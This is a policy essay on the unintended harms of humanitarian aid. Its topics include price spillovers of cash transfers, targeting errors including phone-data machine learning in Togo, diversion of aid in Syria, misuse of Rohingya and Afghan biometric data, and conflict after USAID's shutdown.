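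Their work also raised the estimate of inflation to 1.3%, which is still small. The original study compared villages with more cash nearby to villages with less. But villages trade with one another, so prices had probably risen in both groups, and the comparison missed the increase they shared.

The Center for Global Development post suggests that Kenya and the Philippines had such different results because the Kenyan programme was less intense. It did cover a smaller share of households, since only about a third were eligible. But by Allen and Gentilini's figures, both programmes added about 15% to local incomes, so the amount of money can't be the whole explanation. Pantawid also made regular payments for years, while the Kenyan families knew their money would not be repeated and spent some of it on durable goods. The locations differed too. The main highway from the port of Mombasa runs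 through the Kenyan study area, whereas the harm in the Philippines was concentrated in remote villages.

Kenya was also peaceful and growing during the study, and the researchers finished collecting data before the 2017 election. Where traders have fled or roads are unsafe, local businesses might be less able to meet new demand. Even in peaceful countries, non-recipients might not benefit. The World Bank article mentions research on a public programme in Malawi that found more food insecurity among non-recipients. GiveDirectly is now running a trial across a whole district of Malawi, about six times larger than the Kenyan one relative to the regional economy, to see whether the gains hold at that scale.

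### Resentment over who gets chosen

Any list of aid recipients will contain mistakes. An exclusion error leaves out a household that should have qualified, and an inclusion error adds one that should not have. Neighbours usually have a fair idea of who is poor, so they can see both kinds of mistake.

Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime*, studied a national cash programme in Indonesia that often paid the wrong people. They found that these mistakes increased crime and reduced participation in community groups. The mistakes were not randomly assigned, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the Mexican experiment. A badly run village might, for example, both pay the wrong people and have more crime. But the result fits the suggestion, from the research on World Bank projects in Africa, that people protest over who gets the money.

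Correcting a list of aid recipients can also cause trouble. In 2025, Indonesian officials began checking 12 million recipients of social assistance and removed 1.9 million they judged ineligible. Devpolicy Blog's *Who gets help and why* (2026) describes the waves of protests and complaints that followed, especially from people who thought they were victims of system errors. Some of them may have been right, but even those who were wrong had lost money they had come to rely on and had in effect been accused of cheating on the basis of database records.

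### How a 90% accurate list can favour one side

Mistakes are more dangerous when they fall mostly on one side of an existing dispute. The usual measures of accuracy can hide this imbalance.

A district has 1,000 households, 800 from one group and 200 from a rival group, and 30% of each group is poor. An agency can afford to help 300 households, the same as the number that are poor, and uses a formula to choose which ones.

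| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Poor households | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Poor households chosen | 230 | 20 | 250 |
| Poor households left out | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Better-off households chosen | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The formula classifies 900 of the 1,000 households correctly, so the agency can truthfully report 90% accuracy. But the formula misses 4% of the poor in the larger group and 67% of the poor in the smaller one. The smaller group has a fifth of the district's poor but gets 7% of the places. Its members see 40 of their own poor families go without aid while 48 better-off families in the larger group are paid.

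Reporting accuracy separately for each group only partly reveals this problem. The figures are 93% and 79%, which looks like a moderate gap. They are close because most households in both groups are not poor, and correctly excluding those households counts toward accuracy. To find the problem, an agency has to measure the share of poor households in each group that the formula missed.

This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if the smaller group has fewer phones or if the people who built the formula surveyed mostly the larger group.

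### Choosing recipients by phone in Togo

Togo's government tried selecting aid recipients with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples and uses them to make predictions. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the country had no register of poor households. The government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi, which enrolled and paid people by mobile phone. To extend it to the countryside, the government first used wealth estimates from satellite images to choose the 100 poorest of 397 cantons (small districts). It then had to find the poorest people within them.

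Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, built and evaluated a method for estimating poverty from phone records. They surveyed thousands of phone users about their living conditions and matched the answers to records of how each person used their phone. The software learned which patterns of use went with poverty, then scored every subscriber.

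The budget covered 29% of people in the chosen cantons. The phone method missed 53% of the poorest 29%, while the other methods the government could have used would have missed between 59% and 78%. The worst of these was the government's original rule of paying people with informal jobs, which in these rural areas would have done worse than picking names at random.

Another measure, the AUC, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen one who is not poor. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The phone method scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for choosing whole cantons and 0.64 for choosing whole prefectures, which are larger. Methods that need a full and recent register of households would have done better, scoring up to 0.85 in a national simulation, but Togo had no such register.

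The number of places matched the number of people in the target group, so for every person wrongly excluded, someone else was wrongly included. About 53% of the people the method selected were therefore outside the poorest 29%. Many of them were still poor, since more than half of all Togolese live below the poverty line. But a family that missed out could easily have found a recipient who seemed no worse off.

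The researchers also checked for the kind of bias in the invented example. They found that the phone method did not wrongly exclude women more often than men and produced no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups. Every method produced small differences between groups, and choosing by place produced the largest. This counts in the software's favour, because ethnic groups often live in different areas and a rule based on place can easily favour one of them.

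But that check covered only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households that the researchers could match to an active phone. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone, but only 33% of women did. Women without phones normally could not be paid, and their absence does not count as an error by the software. The government paid women slightly more than men in the first phase, but this did not help those who could not register.

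Aiken and colleagues acknowledge these other barriers and estimate that only about 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If these obstacles were independent of each other and of the software's errors, roughly one in seven of the intended recipients would have got past all three. The obstacles overlap, so the real share was probably different. Still, improving the software would have fixed only part of the problem.

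### Would it work in a war?

Togo was poor but not at war, and some of the conditions that helped there are harder to find in fragile settings. For example, the software was trained on a recent survey. When the researchers used a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of correct choices fell by 10 to 14%, which removed nearly all of the advantage over choosing by place. If half the population of a district has just fled, data could go out of date in a week.

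In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The Afghan data came from 528 rural households in a single province, and it is harder to rank people who are all similarly poor, so the low figure does not show that the method fails in wars. However, relief agencies often have to choose among people who are similarly poor.

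Hunger was even harder to predict. The correlation with food security was between 0.04 and 0.17, so phone records were almost no help in identifying who was short of food. They reflect long-term wealth much better than sudden loss. The software might classify a family as rich even if they fled with nothing last month, leaving behind a house and a shop.

Combining phone records with survey answers can help. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that this raised the AUC to 0.78 in an Afghan anti-poverty programme, though households without phones were still a problem. Adding a survey also brings back the cost and delay that phone records were mainly meant to avoid.

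### What accuracy leaves out

The research on prices and the research on selection measure different things and can lead to opposite recommendations. In the Togo study, selecting individuals worked better than selecting whole places because more money reached the poorest. The researchers also estimated the total benefit to society, assuming that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. That estimate did not include harm to people who were left out, such as the Philippine children.

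Filmer and his colleagues suggest giving money to everyone in selected places, which they think could avoid the price spillovers at moderate extra cost. Nobody in a selected village would be left out and resent the recipients, though people in neighboring villages might. This method would be less accurate by the Togo study's standard, because it pays some people who are not poor.

Whether to choose individuals or include everyone depends on how much harm the people left out would suffer. Novissi's small payments to 29% of people were unlikely to move prices much, so choosing individuals made sense in that respect. But in a long programme that covers most of a remote village, the agency might do better to include the remaining households than to spend money on more precise targeting.

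An AI system designed to find the poorest people could make the wrong choice here by doing so accurately. It will tend to concentrate aid in the poorest and most isolated places, where prices respond most strongly. Its designers could include price risk in the objective, but they would have to anticipate the problem. The World Bank article recommends that governments monitor the prices of perishable, protein-rich foods during cash programmes, and that advice applies equally when software selects the recipients.

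### Finding children nobody counted

Some uses of AI add people to a list without removing anyone, such as the IRC's satellite search for uncounted children to vaccinate in Somalia, which Annan expected to begin in early 2027. If the search works, it will reduce exclusion errors at their source. Vaccination against a contagious disease can also protect unvaccinated neighbours, so its spillovers are more likely to be good than those of cash.

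The search could still miss some groups more than others. Satellites detect new shelters, so they would miss children whose families are staying with relatives in a town. If one clan lives mostly in visible camps and another mostly with host families, a map of "uncounted" children would leave out more of the second clan's children. Even if the search found more children overall, vaccinators would not know which ones were still missing. They could check by visiting a random sample of places where the software found nothing.

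### A tutor that helped stronger students more

A service can be open to everyone in the room and still help some people much more than others. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and the education organisation Fab AI describe their late 2025 trial of an AI tutor in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used the tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks, with two students sharing each device and a teacher leading the lesson.

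Scores in those classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The estimate was imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the exams without knowing which students had used it.

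Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student started ahead. If this relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation above the average would have gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it would have gained about 0.06. The weaker students were not harmed, as far as the trial shows, but they fell further behind their classmates.

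The report acknowledges that new educational technology often widens gaps in this way, and it suggests that motivation, reading and familiarity with devices may be the main barriers. In a country divided by conflict, those barriers are likely to follow existing divisions between groups. If one group had better schools before a war, its children will be better able to use a tutor afterwards. An agency could then worsen a divider even if it gave every child the same tablet.

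Language could have a similar effect. An information service that gives good answers in a national language and poor ones in a minority language favours people who speak the national language, even if everyone is allowed to use it. The IRC designs its tools for dozens of languages, according to Annan, so it is aware of the issue. But the overall pass rate in the Signpost tests could hide a large difference between languages. Publishing the pass rate for each language would be an easy way to find out.

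### Local jobs

Aid agencies are often important employers, so AI can also affect people whom aid leaves out if it changes who gets paid. Many of the moderators who answer questions for Signpost are displaced. If AI drafts their answers, the IRC could use the time saved to answer more people, and nobody would have to lose work. An agency with a shrinking budget might instead employ fewer moderators. The IRC is also testing software that reads photographed records so that staff don't have to copy them by hand. This could save money for treating malnourished children, but some clerks could lose their jobs.

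The Kenyan results suggest that such losses would also affect people who had not lost their jobs. Non-recipients gained because aid money was spent again locally and paid local wages. A moderator's salary is also spent locally, while most of a fee to a foreign software company leaves the area. Using AI when it is cheaper can still be reasonable, especially if the savings pay for more help in the same place. But an agency comparing the two costs should count the wages as a benefit to the district as well as an expense.

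## How control over aid and its data strengthens those in power

Aid agencies need visas, travel permits, bank accounts and local partners, and whoever controls these can demand money or influence in return. The agencies' lists of recipients have also become valuable because a government can use them to find people.

### Permission to work in Syria

From the start of Syria's civil war in 2011 until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, aid agencies based in Damascus needed his government's approval for almost everything they did. The government relied on a UN resolution that gives the affected state the primary role in managing relief on its territory. Giving the state that role makes sense when a government wants to help its whole population, but Assad's government was besieging part of it.

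According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the government stopped agencies from assessing needs themselves, so they planned largely with its figures, which it could inflate or shrink. In 2015 it ignored nearly three quarters of the UN's requests to deliver aid, and only about one request in eight led to a delivery. Officials often said the roads were too dangerous, yet UN convoys sometimes drove through the same areas to deliver aid elsewhere.

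Agencies also had to work through approved partners, mainly the Syrian Arab Red Crescent, which had close ties to the government, and the Syria Trust for Development, headed by the president's wife, Asma al-Assad. About 60% of the UN's aid operations reportedly went through the Red Crescent. A family that got blankets from the Syria Trust had reason to thank the Assads, regardless of who had paid for them. Anderson's project called this channel legitimisation.

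The government also influenced how the UN described the war. Under its pressure, the UN cut ten references to sieges from a draft of its 2016 response plan and changed "conflict" to "events". Agencies needed permission for each monitoring visit, so they could not make unannounced visits to check who was getting the food. Foreign staff who objected risked losing their visas.

Agencies that accepted these terms feared losing access to everyone in government-held areas if they refused. But refusal sometimes worked. In June 2018 the Red Crescent proposed rules that would give it a say in its foreign partners' hiring and choice of suppliers. The partners and their donors pushed back, and the Red Crescent never put the rules into effect. MSF's French section had much less leverage in the Rwandan camps because it withdrew alone.

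### How 51 cents of a dollar disappeared

The Syrian government also made agencies change their dollars at an official rate far below the market one. CSIS's *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, from a Washington think tank, estimates that this cost nearly 51 cents of every aid dollar spent in the country in 2020. The formula behind such an estimate is:

*share lost = 1 − (official rate ÷ market rate)*

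In March 2021, for example, the official rate was 1,500 Syrian pounds to the dollar and the black market rate was 4,700. An agency that changed $100 at the official rate received 150,000 pounds instead of 470,000. If local prices followed the black market rate, the agency could buy only about $32 worth of goods, a loss of 68%. A loss of 51% means that a dollar bought about twice as many pounds on the black market as at the official rate, as was roughly the case in 2020.

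To estimate the total, the researchers searched 779 entries in the UN's procurement database for 2019 and 2020 for contracts that agencies had probably paid in pounds. They found at least $113 million for 2020 and counted $60 million of it as lost, or 53 cents per dollar, slightly more than the headline figure. One of them, Karam Shaar, later told OCCRP, a network of reporters, for its investigation *Millions in UN Funding Flow to War Profiteers and Human Rights Abusers* (2022) that the UN had exchanged about $340 million in 2020 at half the market rate, losing $170 million. The share lost was similar in both estimates, but the estimated loss nearly tripled, which is plausible because the first estimate left out salaries and cash assistance.

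The government may not have received all of this money. Private banks had to sell half of their hard currency to the central bank, so about $30 million of the $60 million would have gone there directly. The rest stayed in a banking system where the central bank also set the rate at which importers could buy dollars. Well-connected importers may have pocketed much of the difference, but Shaar said it was not exactly clear how or where the government had diverted the money. The black-market rate is also an imperfect baseline, because each dollar would have fetched fewer pounds if agencies had sold hundreds of millions of dollars on that market.

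The UN conceded only "a relative impact" on some programmes. Francesco Galtieri, a senior UN official in Damascus, said agencies bought most of their supplies on international and regional markets, according to Associated Press' *Syria lined pockets with millions in aid using distorted exchange rate*. His point is fair, because the 51 cents apply only to money changed into pounds. Galtieri added that the UN had negotiated a "preferential" rate until 2021. If agencies were already getting a better rate in 2020, a calculation based on the ordinary official rate would overstate their losses, but the researchers placed those negotiations in 2021.

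### Who sold to the UN

Some of the same spending went to the government's allies. UN agencies bought about $406 million of goods and services in Syria in 2019 and 2020, and withheld the names of suppliers who received $75 million of it. Two research groups, the Syrian Legal Development Program and the Observatory of Political and Economic Networks, examined the 100 largest named suppliers, who received $294 million. OCCRP reports that about $137 million of this went to companies the groups rated as high or very high risk.

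One supplier, Desert Falcon, sold more than $1 million of clothing, electronics and other goods to two UN agencies. Its owners were a member of parliament and Fadi Ahmad, who commanded a pro-government militia in Damascus when it took part in a massacre of dozens of people in 2013.

Some companies in the total were less serious cases. The "high risk" group included firms whose owners sat in parliament or that had held state contracts. Such firms are hard to avoid in a country where the ruling family's allies dominate business. But this group received only 10% of the money studied. Companies rated "very high risk", for reasons such as links to abuses, militias or the seizure of displaced people's land, received 36%.

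The UN presumably received the goods it bought for the $137 million, so that sum is not a loss in the same sense as the $60 million. The suppliers' gain was their profit and the standing that comes with a UN contract. Adding the two figures would count some contracts twice.

Galtieri replied that the UN had strengthened its checks over the previous two years, that it dropped suppliers when the evidence justified it, and that donors could request contract details through a formal audit. He also said UN agencies took care to understand conflict sensitivity in Syria and "do no harm". He may have been sincere, but outsiders could not check this claim for suppliers whose names the UN withheld.

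### Aid in Rwanda before the genocide

Aid can strengthen a harmful government in peacetime as well. Before 1994, donors considered Rwanda one of Africa's better-run countries. The political scientist Peter Uvin argued in his 1998 book *Aiding Violence* that this reputation was part of the problem. Aid projects worked through the state, and their jobs, vehicles and contracts went mostly to educated and well-connected people. Poor farmers saw this wealth but got little of it, while officials told them how to live. Uvin thought the resulting frustration made it easier for extremists to turn them against the Tutsi.

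Donors in Rwanda treated ethnic discrimination as a political matter outside their work. They ran projects while the country had ethnic quotas and identity cards that stated whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, and they kept funding the government after massacres of Tutsi began in 1990.

Uvin's argument is strongest as a criticism of how donors measured success. Before the genocide, Rwanda was doing well by their indicators, such as roads built and economic growth. Uvin did not claim that aid caused the genocide, and his evidence could not have shown that it did. Other countries were unequal and received a great deal of aid without anything comparable happening, and Rwanda also had a civil war, a collapse in coffee prices and leaders who chose mass murder.

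Rwanda's identity cards were older than the aid programmes. Belgian colonial officials introduced them in the 1930s and recorded ethnicity on them for administrative reasons, but this gave a later government a tool for genocide. In 1994, killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi.

### The Rohingya register

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in Myanmar, which denies most of them citizenship. In 2017, Myanmar's security forces drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering them in June 2018. They collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family's home village, and the government issued the "Smart Card" that refugees needed to get aid.

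Bangladesh then used the data to draw up lists for Myanmar, which wanted to decide who was eligible to return. Between 2018 and 2021 it submitted at least 830,000 names, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). UNHCR said it played no part in drawing up the lists, but told Human Rights Watch that from 2019 they contained data from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints.

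Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that no one had mentioned sharing data with Myanmar when they registered. The other was asked for permission but believed he would not get the card if he refused. One of the 23 found a box marked "yes" on his receipt, which was in English. Only three of the 24 could read English. The 21 who later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return went into hiding in other camps. At the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced any of them back.

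UNHCR's *News comment* (2021) gives a very different account. UNHCR maintains that staff asked about Myanmar separately and explicitly, confirmed each family's answer at least twice, and told refugees that refusing would not affect their aid. It also had a good reason to collect the data, because most Rohingya have no papers proving they come from Myanmar, and a record of their former homes could support their right to return.

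Twenty-four people cannot represent hundreds of thousands, and most of the 24 were already on Myanmar's cleared list. But some of the evidence against UNHCR does not depend on their memories. In November 2018 a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation", though UNHCR says Reuters took the remark out of context. UNHCR staff also acknowledged that they had not carried out a full data protection impact assessment, which the organization's policy required. UNHCR said the vast majority of refugees had consented, but did not say how many had refused.

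Myanmar's military-backed government still uses the lists. Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh* (2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 the government had verified 308,797 of 828,824 names as former residents. It said it could not verify another 113,507 and accused 4,241 of involvement in terrorism. The first return arrangements, in 2018 and 2019, brought nobody back. So far the lists have not helped refugees go home, but they have let the state that expelled them decide who belongs there and accuse thousands of them of links to terrorism.

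Refugees who refuse registration can lose their aid. In 2025, 300 to 400 families, most of whom had lived in the camps since the early 1990s, refused to give fingerprints and iris scans, and UNHCR and Bangladesh cut off their food and cooking fuel. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that the families feared their data would reach the Bangladeshi or Myanmar authorities. UNHCR answered that biometrics prevent fraud and help keep donors' confidence when money is short. It also said the suspensions had created no specific protection risks, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of food rations.

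Meanwhile, more Bangladeshi offices have asked for the data. By August 2025 the Election Commission had spent six months seeking access to the fingerprints to keep refugees off the voter rolls, but UNHCR had not yet granted it, according to the bdnews24 report *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025). UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* now tells refugees that the commission, the passport department, the telecoms regulator and several ministries will have access through a new government database. The promised benefits include being able to buy SIM cards legally. Refugees who refuse may be deregistered and lose assistance. Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it will not pass the data to Myanmar, but UNHCR would have little power to enforce that promise once the data were in a government database.

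### Who may hold the list in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sana'a, also recognised the value of a recipient list. In December 2018 WFP discovered that a local partner connected to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting food. In response, it pressed for biometric registration so that it could choose and identify recipients itself. In April 2019 Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop. *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019) cites sources who said the leaders had realised that the new system bypassed their supervision.

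The Houthis argued that WFP's control of the data violated Yemeni law, and wanted a welfare agency in Sana'a to run the process. They said they had offered alternatives, including ration cards and cash in place of food. They distrusted WFP partly because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were bombing them, helped fund it. WFP had also just partnered with Palantir, an American data company known for its work with intelligence agencies. Clausen and Martins (2021) write in *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* that the partnership made the Houthi charge that WFP could be a front for spying more credible.

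The Houthis were probably protecting a source of income and influence, but they also had some reason to worry about the data. A register of millions of people in enemy territory would interest any intelligence service, whatever WFP intended.

In June 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) suspended food aid for 850,000 people in Sana'a city, but kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers. It resumed aid that August after the Houthis agreed to registration, but the biometric system was still not fully running in early 2020, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*. By mid-2021 WFP had registered more than 1.6 million people in the government-held south, while the Houthis continued to stall. After the Houthi authorities detained UN staff and seized offices, WFP stopped work in the north in August 2025 and began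 dismissing its employees there in January 2026, according to Hallam's *Yemen* (2026).

### Afghanistan's records after 2021

One worry about registers is that a different government may inherit them. In Afghanistan, foreign donors had paid for biometric systems that covered soldiers, police, civil servants and holders of the national identity card. The Taliban captured much of this in August 2021, along with some of the American military's handheld scanners. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that the Taliban controlled systems holding sensitive data on people who had worked for the old government. A former commander told the organisation that the Taliban had detained him and scanned his fingerprints and irises to check whether he had been in the military.

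Such accounts do not show how often the Taliban found people this way. They could also have found them through neighbours, payrolls or paper files. But such records did get out of American control. In 2022 Matthias Marx, a German security researcher, bought an old American scanner on eBay for $68 and found records of 2,632 people on it, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

Most of these systems served the army and the state, so they are only indirect evidence about aid. They are more relevant to how long a safeguard lasts. A data-sharing agreement binds the government that signs it, but fingerprints can still identify people after that government falls.

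### The case for registration

Registers can still be worth their risks. Many Yemenis have no identity documents, and Clausen and Martins point out that fingerprints are harder to steal or forge than paper documents. A registered family that flees can also claim its rations elsewhere. The count at Benaco showed how many false names can build up when local leaders control the list. When donors pay for only half of what an operation needs, rations claimed under false names leave less food for the people who need it.

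WFP has not published a measurement of how much fraud biometrics prevented in Yemen. Better evidence comes from India, where Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied payment cards linked to fingerprints in a large randomised trial. The cards significantly reduced the money lost between the government and recipients, and did not make it harder for people to take part. This result may not hold in Yemen, however, because India's officials were not at war with the people they registered.

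The benefits and the risks come partly from different designs. To confirm that a woman is the person named on her ration card, a scanner needs to compare her fingerprint with only one other, which could be stored on the card itself. To check that she has not registered twice under a false name, a computer has to compare her with everyone else, which usually requires a central database. An agency mainly worried about stolen cards can therefore avoid building the database that an authority would most like to capture, but one worried about false names usually has to weigh the fraud it could prevent against the risk of creating that database.

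Neither design stops fighters from taxing food after people have collected it, or a central bank from taking half of its value.

### What AI adds

The misuse of data described so far did not require AI. In 1994, the men at the roadblocks read identity cards one at a time. A government with a digital register could now search a million records in minutes, match names that clerks had spelled differently, and look for faces in photographs from a protest.

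Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative warn that AI makes it easy to link aid data to other sources and sort people into categories that nobody had in mind when collecting it. They imagine a system that combines survey answers, location data and reports of abuse to give each household a risk level. A family could lose its aid because of a mistake and might never learn why.

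Leaving a sensitive field blank also protects people less than it used to. The new cards in Bangladesh do not list the holder as Rohingya, but software could easily infer this from a home village and the names of relatives. Togo estimated poverty from phone records, which can also show where people sleep and whom they call.

Wrong inferences can be as dangerous as right ones. Suppose a government compares photographs of 1,000 suspects with a register of 830,000 refugees, using software that wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons (an invented rate). The software makes 830 million comparisons and produces about 8,300 false matches. Even if every suspect is in the register and the software finds them all, only about one match in nine is correct. A careful official would treat the matches as leads to check, but a less careful one would treat all 9,300 as suspects.

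### Dependence on suppliers

AI also gives power to the companies that supply it. Vinck and Pham expect most agencies to end up with whatever tool is cheapest and already built into their software, usually a commercial product whose terms few agencies read, let alone negotiate. The supplier then decides what the system does, which languages it handles well and how much outsiders may inspect. The supplier may interrupt an agency's work by withdrawing, but it can also influence that work every day while it stays.

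This resembles the position of the Syrian government, which could set terms because agencies had nowhere else to go. The comparison is limited because a software company has competitors and no army. It fits best where an agency has put years of records into one system and cannot easily move them. The Palantir case shows that a supplier's reputation can also affect whether a warring party trusts the agency.

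Vinck and Pham prefer shared, open systems that agencies and affected people help to govern. They co-founded KoboToolbox, an open-source survey platform that is adding AI features, so they have a stake in this answer. They admit that open code alone does not make a tool trustworthy. Open code would also have done little for the Rohingya, whose data reached Myanmar through an agreement between governments.

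### Who can say no

Governments may soon use such systems in their own relief decisions. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, found relatively few public examples so far, but want officials to consider this use before the pressure to adopt AI grows. In one of their hypothetical cases, a state uses facial recognition at aid sites. The software compares each face with a register of eligible people and reports a match, no match or uncertainty.

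The law of war forbids parties to discriminate in giving relief, and Lewis and Wiheba argue that this duty falls on people, not machines. They therefore ask whether the responsible official knows what the law requires, intends to follow it and can still question the software's answer. An official who turns away everyone the software does not recognise would fail this test, even if the official formally makes the final decision.

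The test is useful for a government that wants to obey the law, but it offers less protection against one like Assad's, whose officials knew which towns they were keeping food from. Software could give such officials an excuse, since turning a family away for "no match" looks like a technical error. An agency could look for this by comparing refusals across groups and districts, if the government let it see the records.

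Vinck and Pham also want affected people to have a right to refuse some uses of their data, and in some cases they want those uses banned outright. A right to refuse means little if people lose aid when they use it. The families in Bangladesh were allowed to refuse the iris scan, but they lost their rations when they did.

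## Replacing local services, and what happens when help stops

A foreign donor that pays for a clinic may be doing something the health ministry would otherwise have done. Anderson and her colleagues called this substitution. In a war, the money the ministry saves may go to the army. The ministry may also lose the staff and routines it needs to run a clinic, and people may not notice this until the donor leaves.

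### How a clinic can pay for soldiers

Suppose a hypothetical government spends $30 million a year on clinics, and a donor offers another $20 million. If the government keeps up its own spending, the clinics get $50 million. If it moves $15 million of its own money to the army, the clinics get $35 million, and the donor has in effect added $5 million to health care and $15 million to the army. The donor's accounts would look the same either way, because every dollar it gave went to a clinic. The donor would have to know what the government would have spent without the gift to find the problem.

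Substitution is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what a government would have spent without aid. The commentary *Foreign Aid in Transition* puts USAID's funding for Ethiopia between 2001 and 2024 at $16.69 billion. *Navigating independence* (Ibrahim and Mohamed, 2025) puts the agency's support for Somalia at $1.1 billion a year. These sums indicate how much substitution was possible, but not how much took place. For example, a government that never ran many clinics would have had little health spending to move elsewhere when aid arrived.

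Substitution can also weaken local capacity, even when it doesn't free any money. If relief agencies pay nurses and accountants more than a ministry can, the ministry loses its best people. A village committee that used to collect fees to repair a pump may stop meeting once an NGO repairs it for free. Training a nurse takes several years, so this damage takes longer to undo than a budget change, which a finance minister can reverse within a year.

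### The closure of USAID

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze American foreign aid and ordered USAID, then the largest national aid agency in the world, to stop work. *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown* (Nicolini and Sabatini, 2026) describes how partner organisations were told, typically by email, to stop immediately, with no provision for winding projects down. Local salaries went unpaid, and shipments of food and medicine were stranded at ports.

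Life-saving work was officially allowed to continue, but the money nearly stopped. *Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham, 2026) shows that between the stop-work order and 10 March, spending on USAID was 3% of the usual amount for those weeks. The administration then cancelled about 83% of the agency's programmes, but only about 34% by value, according to an estimate Graham cites. Humanitarian and health programmes were cut less than most others. The surviving projects ran short of money again from April to mid-June.

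Some people lost help before anyone could replace it. *Trump Officials Celebrated With Cake After Slashing Aid* (Barry-Jester, Murphy and DiCampo, 2025) describes how Tor Top's mother, in South Sudan, caught cholera two weeks after the nearby clinic closed. He set out with her by canoe for the nearest hospital, eight hours away, but she died before they were halfway there.

Some governments stepped in. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, and South Africa helped cover gaps in HIV treatment, according to Michigan Public's *A study investigates* (2026). These cases look like substitution in reverse, since both governments found money once the donor stopped paying, but they do not show that either had deliberately relied on donors to pay. Poorer states have less money to replace lost aid. Researchers at LSE and Duke University found severe and sustained declines in HIV services in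 Uganda and Zimbabwe.

### Did violence increase?

Most cuts in aid are partly a response to events in the recipient country, but USAID closed because of American politics. Researchers could therefore compare places that had relied on it heavily with places that had not, and see whether their levels of violence moved apart. In simplified form:

*effect = change in conflict where USAID had spent a lot − change in conflict where it had spent little*

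Dominic Rohner and four colleagues made this comparison in *Aiding Peace or Conflict?*, published in *Science* in May 2026. They studied 870 regions of Africa for ten months before and ten months after the shutdown. RUSI's *Development Aid as Security Policy?*, by the same five researchers, gives their main results. A region at the 75th percentile of American aid had 10.6% more conflict events, 6.9% more battles and 9.3% more deaths in battle than a region with no American aid.

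The team also tracked the gap over time, and this second method showed 12.3% more conflict events. Harris Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where one of the researchers works, publicised that figure. Some news reports appear to have mixed the two sets of results, but the difference between them is too small to matter much.

*Do aid cuts fuel violent conflict in Africa?* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that the chance of a region having any conflict rose by 3.1 percentage points, or 6.5%. That implies a starting chance of about 48%, so many of these regions were already violent.

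The recorded amount of aid seems small for such an effect. HEC Lausanne's *USAID shutdown has fuelled violence in Africa* (2026) puts the threshold for the top quarter of regions at $251 per 1,000 people, or about 25 cents each. The aid data cover 2017 to 2020, and Graham notes that the underlying database gives locations for only about a fifth of aid by value. So regions near the threshold probably received much more than 25 cents a head, and some regions listed as having no aid probably received some. Random errors of this kind would normally make the effect look smaller than it was.

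The method also measures only relative change. It could find the same effect if violence rose everywhere but faster in regions that had relied on USAID, or if it fell everywhere but more slowly in those regions. The State Department replied to the study by pointing to the administration's progress towards peace in Africa. Even if that progress was real, it would not contradict the study's comparison between regions.

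Zia Mehrabi, who studies food security at the University of Colorado Boulder, reanalysed the data and remained unconvinced. He told Grist that ten months was too short and that the study did not separate USAID's closure from simultaneous cuts to other American funding. His second objection is a good reason not to attribute the whole effect to one agency, but it matters less for the question of what happens when a lot of aid stops suddenly, whichever agency funded it.

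### Why the estimates differ

Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026), in *Aid, Interrupted*, split 44 countries in sub-Saharan Africa into two halves by how much USAID money each received per person in 2024, then compared the halves. For all types of conflict combined, they could not distinguish the effect of the aid stopping from zero. But they found that battles rose by 12% in the first months, and militia attacks on civilians rose by 10 to 14% several months later. In countries with weak institutions, armed violence rose by 15 to 20% and stayed high.

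These narrower results need some caution. Tan and colleagues made 108 estimates, one for each of nine types of conflict in each of twelve months. If the shutdown had no effect, about five of them would look statistically significant by chance. The rise in battles is probably real, because it came at a plausible time and other researchers found one too, but the militia result has less support.

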